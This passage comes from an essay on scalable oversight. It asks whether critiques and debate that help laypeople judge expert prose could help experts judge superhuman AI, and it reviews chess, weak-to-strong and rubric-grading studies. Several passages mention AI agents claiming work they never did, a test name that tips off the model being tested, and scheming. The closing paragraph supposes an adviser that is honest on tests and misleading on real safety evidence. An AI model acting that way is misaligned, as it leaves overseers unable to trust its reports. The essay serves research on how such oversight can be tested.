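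Carro and colleagues avoided the first problem by giving each person only one debate. They had calculated that they needed at least 200 people, or 20 for each combination of procedure and initial belief, to detect a medium-sized interaction between the two. Comparing two procedures directly requires far more people. With 92 people in the debate group and about 80 in the consultancy group, they could reliably detect only differences of about 21 percentage points or more.

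The test on new pairs will probably need a larger sample than the main test, because readers are unlikely to keep the full benefit once the help is gone. If accuracy rises only from 55% to 60%, each group needs about 1,530 judgments. Detecting a difference between debate and a single critique could take even more, about 4,000 judgments per group if readers reach 65% with one and 62% with the other. A first experiment should therefore have one main comparison, chosen in advance, preferably between a single critique and no help.

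## From expert-level work to work beyond the experts

Suppose that critiques turned out to help general readers match the experts' choices in the prose experiment. A developer would like to conclude that critiques could also help experts judge an AI system that outperforms them all. The argument would go like this:

1. The method brings laypeople's verdicts close to those of experts in a domain of taste.
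2. The gap between laypeople and experts resembles the gap between experts and a superhuman AI system.
3. So the method will help experts judge superhuman work.

Nobody has yet shown that any method helps laypeople judge as well as experts in a domain of taste. The nearest evidence is that debate has helped people judge factual claims, which are easier to check than prose. But the idea is easy to test, and if a method can't help readers judge short passages that experts agree about, there is less reason to expect it to help with harder work. Such a failure might only show, though, that critics can cite little specific evidence when they argue about prose.

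The claim that the two gaps resemble each other is harder to defend. A poet was once a layperson, reads the same words as everyone else, and can usually describe a fault in terms that a layperson understands. An AI system may be much less like the people judging it. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, expect AI agents that do research to make mistakes no human colleague would make. For example, an agent might name a test file "scheming_test.py", which would reveal the test's purpose to the model taking it. Some of the agents' arguments may also rest on concepts that people can't understand.

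The best reply is that supervisors may never face the whole gap at once. In the plan that Bowkis and colleagues examine, each AI system helps people check a only slightly more capable successor. If no step is larger than the gap between a keen reader and an editor, experiments with readers and editors might cover the relevant range. But each check relies on the one before it, so one mistaken approval could undermine every later check.

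Even if the two gaps were alike, a single experiment would be weak evidence for the conclusion. A better test would try the method on people with different levels of expertise, such as occasional readers, keen readers and creative writing students. If the benefit held steady as the gap between them and the experts widened, researchers could reasonably expect it to persist at a somewhat wider gap. If it shrank, they could estimate the gap at which it would disappear.

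Chess allows a more direct test, because engines already outplay every human. (Prose may be heading the same way, since trained readers preferred a fine-tuned model's imitations to their colleagues'.) Masters are experts compared with beginners but laypeople compared with engines, so an experimenter could study both gaps in the same game. Beginners would choose between moves that masters can tell apart, masters would choose between moves that only an engine can tell apart, and both groups would get the same kind of critique. If the critiques helped only the beginners, that would cast doubt, even in chess, on whether laypeople judging expert work resemble experts judging work beyond their own ability.

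### Teaching AlphaZero's ideas to grandmasters

A superhuman player's ideas needn't be entirely foreign to people. AlphaZero was trained without human games, yet *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues, 2022) reports that many human chess concepts can be recovered from the activity inside its network. This supports the resemblance between the gaps, but it doesn't explain what makes AlphaZero better than human players.

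Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, looked for ideas that human players lack. Before it moves, AlphaZero compares many possible lines of play. The researchers took a line it chose and a worse one it rejected, and searched for a direction v in the network's activity on which the chosen line scored at least as high at every step:

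minimize ‖v‖₁ subject to v · z⁺ₜ ≥ v · z⁻ₜ for every step t

Here z⁺ₜ and z⁻ₜ are the network's activity at step t of the chosen and rejected lines. Minimizing ‖v‖₁, the sum of the absolute values of v's entries, pushes most of them to zero, which keeps the concept simple. For plans that avoid something, such as losing a piece, the inequality is reversed.

Most of the directions found this way were useless for teaching, so the researchers applied two filters. For the first, they took an earlier version of AlphaZero that rarely found the moves a concept called for, trained it on positions illustrating the concept, and tested it on new ones. It learned more from these positions than from random positions from AlphaZero's games. This filter removed 97.6% of the candidates. The second filter kept only concepts that were described better by patterns from AlphaZero's games than by patterns from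 human games, which removed 27.1% of the rest. Fewer than 2% of the candidates passed both filters.

The students were four grandmasters, including Dommaraju Gukesh and the former world champion Vladimir Kramnik. Each first attempted four puzzles for each of three or four concepts. They then studied the same puzzles alongside AlphaZero's preferred lines, and finally attempted new puzzles on the same concepts. Nobody named the concepts or explained them in words. A puzzle counted as solved if the grandmaster chose AlphaZero's move.

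| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| All | 13 of 52 | 24 of 51 |

Overall, the share of puzzles the grandmasters solved rose from 25% to 47%. They improved on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed level on three and got worse on two, and their average gain was 0.85 puzzles per concept. Schut and colleagues report a standard error of 0.12 for this average. If each concept counts as one observation, the counts imply a standard error of at least 0.3, so the gain is less certain but still statistically significant.

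It is less clear whether the grandmasters learned the particular concepts or only that these puzzles reward strange-looking moves. The researchers acknowledge the second possibility but think it is less likely with players who look for unusual ideas all the time. A second group of grandmasters who studied unrelated AlphaZero puzzles would have helped to settle the matter, but the researchers made that kind of comparison only for the AI student.

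In one puzzle, the natural move for White was to bring a bishop to e3. AlphaZero first played it to g5, inviting Black to chase it away with a pawn, and then retreated to e3. The pawn's advance weakened the shelter around Black's king enough that White could later give up the queen for a bishop and a knight, a sacrifice that would have lost without the pawn move. The grandmaster had chosen the natural move, and called AlphaZero's "clever" after seeing the line. The same player went from solving none of four puzzles on this concept to solving two of four.

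An earlier version of the study, *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023), adds that in the final round the grandmasters often mentioned AlphaZero's move in their comments and then chose another. They may have trusted familiar strategies more. They may also have been right about how a human should play, because AlphaZero has no reason to avoid a slow or complicated win, while a person with limited time and energy often does better with a safer move.

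Success was measurable because AlphaZero's skill is established by winning games rather than by anyone's opinion, so a player who learns to choose its moves has probably improved. Poets who learned to pick the poems an AI system ranked highest might only have learned its preferences. Even in chess, matching AlphaZero's moves is an indirect measure of playing well. A stricter test would have the grandmasters play on from such positions against a strong engine, before and after the lessons.

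The lessons also came from a system with no incentive to mislead anyone. If someone had secretly replaced AlphaZero's lines with plausible but slightly worse ones, the grandmasters might have learned those just as well, and their scores would also have risen if the worse lines were graded as correct.

### Weak supervisors and strong students

A different line of research replaced the human supervisor with a small AI model. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, at OpenAI, trained a small model on correct answers and then trained a much larger one on the small model's predictions, mistakes included. They asked how much of the larger model's ability this would bring out, using a measure called the performance gap recovered:

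PGR = (student − supervisor) / (ceiling − supervisor)

The ceiling is the large model's score when it trains on correct answers. If the supervisor solves 40% of puzzles, the student solves 50%, and the ceiling is 80%, the PGR is 10/40, or 25%.

On chess puzzles, where the models had to find the best move, the weakest supervisors recovered almost none of the gap. When supervisor and student were close in size, the PGR could exceed 40%. For a given supervisor, the PGR fell as the student grew. Results improved when the small model taught a slightly larger one, which then taught a larger one again, and so on. This somewhat supports the plan of having each AI system check a slightly more capable successor. But training in steps helped only a little on language tasks and not at all on predicting which chatbot answers people prefer.

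On language tasks, the PGR rose with the student's size instead of falling. Trends can therefore differ in direction between domains, so a trend measured with readers may not hold for research. The PGR was usually about 10% for predicting people's preferences, the task most like judging taste.

Burns and colleagues give two reasons their setup may be too easy. The models had already been trained on a great deal of human-level work, so their abilities may have been easy to elicit. The models had also learned little about how small models err, whereas a superhuman system will probably be very good at predicting human errors and could learn to reproduce them.

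Domains of taste would be good for studying that second problem. A language model has been trained on countless reviews and comments, so it can probably predict what general readers like. An experimenter could train a strong model on general readers' choices between prose excerpts and test whether its own choices end up closer to theirs or to the experts'. In early experiments by Burns and colleagues, student models did better when the supervisor's errors were hard to imitate, but a shared liking for smooth prose is presumably easy to imitate.

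The models in the 2023 study are long obsolete, but the measure is still in use. According to Bowkis and colleagues, AI agents now do their own research to raise the PGR. People still chose that target, but Bowkis and colleagues worry about a later stage in which agents invent the measures too, because a flaw in a measure would spread to all the research that relies on it.

### Catching an engine in a contradiction

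Experts who can't tell whether a judgment is right can sometimes show that two judgments contradict each other. Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023) tested the chess engine Leela Chess Zero this way in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*. If a position has no pawns and neither side can castle, rotating the board doesn't change who is winning, so Leela should give the same evaluation before and after the rotation.

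Leela's evaluations were usually consistent. On a scale from −1 for a certain loss to 1 for a certain win, they shifted by more than 0.5 in roughly 180 of 200,000 such positions, or about 0.09%. Deliberately looking for failures turned up as many as nine times more than random sampling. Letting Leela search eight times as many continuations reduced the number of failures, but only by a factor of between 3 and 6.6.

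Some of the failures were serious. In a position from a master-level game, Leela estimated Black's chance of winning at 68% and recommended a move that allowed White to force checkmate. After that move, its estimate fell to 0%. A club player could have noticed the contradiction without being able to evaluate the original position.

A contradiction proves that at least one verdict is wrong, but not which one. Passing the check doesn't prove that the verdicts are right, since an engine that called every position a draw would be perfectly consistent. Fluri and colleagues also tested language models on questions where no engine could supply the answer. When they asked GPT-3.5 to make bail decisions, it was sometimes more likely to grant bail after they added a crime to the suspect's record.

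Later work on AI judges of writing has used the same idea. Haverals and Martin, for instance, swapped authorship labels. Adding a crime to a suspect's record shouldn't help the suspect, but few changes to a poem have an effect that everyone must accept. Even adding a cliché may improve a comic poem. Safety evidence allows more checks of this kind. For example, if an AI reviewer becomes more confident when it receives the same experiment twice under different titles, anyone can see that it has made a mistake.

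### Whether experts agree about research

Supervisors of advanced AI will have to judge whether a research plan is sound, or whether an experiment provides any evidence about the safety of a new model. Bowkis and colleagues, at the UK's AI Security Institute, consider a programme in which AI agents do most of this research. The programme would produce an estimate of how likely the next AI system is to be scheming, meaning covertly pursuing a hidden goal.

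Debate and similar methods break a hard question into smaller ones that a person can answer. Bowkis and colleagues argue that some of the smaller questions will still need judgment. For example, if an experiment used a model deliberately trained to misbehave, someone has to decide how far the result applies to models without that training. Experts may disagree, and one bad answer can invalidate the whole assessment. Breaking up the question is still worthwhile if the parts are easier to judge than the whole, but nobody knows how often that is true of safety research. The lay judge of the funeral poem had the same difficulty, since even the question about a single line that was one beat short needed judgment.

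Combining the answers is difficult too. Suppose that ten papers each suggest that a model is safe, and each has a 20% chance of being misleading. If their errors are independent, all ten are misleading about once in ten million cases. But if all ten depend on the same assumption, and it has a 5% chance of being false, they could all be misleading one time in 20. Counting the papers that agree doesn't show whether they share an assumption, just as counting a wine panel's votes doesn't show whether the judges are following the same fashion.

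Bowkis and colleagues classify writing as a task on which people can give reliable feedback. But general readers liked prompted AI prose that trained readers rejected, which suggests that the reliability of feedback depends on who gives it.

We don't know how far experts agree when they judge research produced by AI, and the little evidence available isn't encouraging. In *Skill-Augmented AI Agents for Medical Research Analysis*, Yao, Sun and colleagues (2026) had AI systems write 21 plans for finding genes that predict how lung cancer patients respond to immunotherapy. Some of the systems could use a package of research instructions published by the authors' company. Two experts scored every plan from 1 to 7 without knowing how it was produced. For overall quality, the intraclass correlation (ICC) of a single rating was −0.15.

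A share of variation can't be negative, but the estimate drops below zero when two experts' scores for the same plan differ more than chance would predict from the spread of scores across plans. The experts' scores were usually close, differing by 0.67 points on average. But the plans with and without the package averaged 5.50 and 5.11, so there was little difference in quality to detect. With only 21 plans and two experts, the estimate is also very imprecise, with a rough 95% interval from −0.5 to 0.3. The result shows that these two experts' scores could not serve as an answer key for these plans, but it doesn't show that experts can't recognize a bad plan.

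Reviewers who knew biomedicine but not this specialty also rated the plans. When one model used the package, these reviewers scored its plans 1.68 points higher, but the experts scored them no higher. Yao and colleagues suspect that the package made the plans more readable without fixing their scientific problems. The comparison involves only three plans, but its result is what one would expect if polish impresses people who can't judge the substance.

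### What rubrics miss

Experts might do better to write down what they want in advance. For *Into the Unknown*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) asked scientists, mostly from US national laboratories, to propose 15 follow-ups to their own papers and set conditions for success. An AI system turned these into rubrics, which the scientists edited. Nine AI agents then each attempted every project. GPT-6-Astra, the model behind one of the agents, graded all 135 papers, and none met all the conditions.

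Detecting many of the failures required no scientific taste. In 114 papers, the grader found problems such as claims of work the agent had never done or numbers that contradicted the agent's records. GPT-6-Astra did best, avoiding such problems in 11 of its 15 papers, though it was grading its own work. If agents keep improving at this, a larger share of the remaining faults will require judgment to detect.

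To test the rubrics, the researchers gave each scientist three of the AI papers without saying which agent had written them. They split the scientists' comments into separate criticisms and checked whether the rubric covered each one and whether the grader reached the same verdict. The counts in the table are calculated from the percentages Lee and colleagues report.

| Question to the scientist | Criticisms | Covered by rubric | Covered, and grader agreed |
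|---|---|---|---|
| Did the paper meet the goal? | 41 | 41 | 41 |
| What are its major weaknesses? | 133 | 125 | 104 |
| Does it match your paper in quality and impact? | 73 | 55 | 35 |

The rubric and grader together captured all the criticisms about meeting the goal but fewer than half of those about quality. One scientist complained that the papers "do not tell a story." Another said that a paper summarized earlier research without explaining how it had motivated the new method. The rubric covered this, but the grader counted it as met because the paper compared its method with several earlier ones.

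Even the good results may overstate the grader's accuracy. The test starts from what the scientists criticized, so a grader that found fault with everything would also have matched most of their verdicts. Only one scientist judged each paper, so nobody knows whether another would have raised the same objections about quality.

### Bottling the experts

Goldfarb, Hall and colleagues (2026), in *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale*, tried to capture how experts reason as well as what they conclude. Their company, Forum AI, sells this kind of evaluation, and their first subject was how chatbots report the news. They interviewed senior specialists about specific AI answers and turned the interviews into written standards. Other experts used the standards to label a set of examples, a senior expert settled their disagreements, and the researchers adjusted an AI judge until it reproduced the final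 labels.

Two experts who had not written the standards agreed well about what type of source a chatbot had cited (Krippendorff's alpha 0.83) and fairly well about whether an answer was politically neutral (0.72). The AI judge's F1 scores against the settled labels were 0.81 and 0.86, respectively. F1 combines missed cases and false alarms, and a perfect match scores 1. The experts agreed better than most of the wine, music or poetry panels, but their task was easier. Whether a source is a newspaper or a think tank is mostly a factual question, and the neutrality standard is a flowchart with worked examples. People can follow the flowchart and agree with each other even if it defines neutrality incorrectly.

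The AI judge's ranking of individual sources correlated at 0.76 with the experts', but its ranking of whole answers by the overall quality of their sources correlated at only 0.37. Two AI coding agents that wrote their own standards without seeing any expert labels did worse, at 0.14 and 0.16. The experts' standards therefore contained something the agents didn't guess, but this comparison can't show that those standards were better, because the experts' labels served as the answer key.

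Goldfarb and colleagues accept that a different panel might have produced different standards, and that settling every disagreement hides cases where reasonable experts differ. They also cite the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein, who found that expert intuition deserves trust when a field has stable patterns and experts get enough feedback to learn them. Doctors often find out whether their patients recovered, but nobody has had years of feedback on whether a safety experiment correctly predicted the behaviour of a superhuman system. An automated judge can apply experts' existing judgment to far more cases than they could read, but it can't supply judgment they never had the chance to develop.

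### Which findings may carry over

Findings about how people use advice seem the most likely to apply to experts judging superhuman work. Some judges repeat a critic's claims without checking them, and the ratings of teaching videos showed that knowing the subject doesn't reliably prevent this. Experiments with readers could measure whether people trust a critique more when it is longer or sounds more confident, and the answer may not depend much on whether the critique is of a short story or a safety report. Experts can also trust advice too little, as the grandmasters may have done when they considered AlphaZero's move and went back to a familiar one.

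The arithmetic of pooling judgments is the same in any subject, and pooling does not remove errors that reviewers share. If a single reviewer of research plans had a reliability of 0.1, a panel would need 81 reviewers to reach 0.9, and few specialties have that many available.

In the prose experiment, researchers have an answer key, so they can see when a method has failed and drop it. They won't have one for work beyond the experts. When nobody knows the right answer, a method that makes experts confidently wrong looks the same as one that makes them right. Bowkis and colleagues recommend testing oversight methods on tasks that experts can judge and non-experts can't, which is the argument for using domains of taste. They also suggest testing on finished research projects whose results appeared after a model's training data ended. Those results supply the answer, as the result of a game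 does in chess. Such projects are closer to the judgments that safety research needs, though they include only problems that people were able to solve.

What counts as good evidence in research also changes as the work goes on, whereas six experts can label a set of prose excerpts once and the labels will serve for the whole experiment. Most physicists in the 19th century believed that light travelled through an invisible medium, the ether, so a panel of them would have agreed about it and been wrong. Bowkis and colleagues expect AI-written safety assessments to drift towards unfamiliar concepts, so reviewers may have to learn a new standard from the system whose work they are judging.

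The advisers in these experiments also had no goals beyond the task. A debater argued for whichever side the experimenter assigned, and AlphaZero was trained only to win at chess. A superhuman adviser might care what verdict people reach, especially if the verdict decides whether they deploy its successor. If it could tell that an exercise about short stories was only a test, it might give honest help there and mislead the same reviewers about safety evidence.
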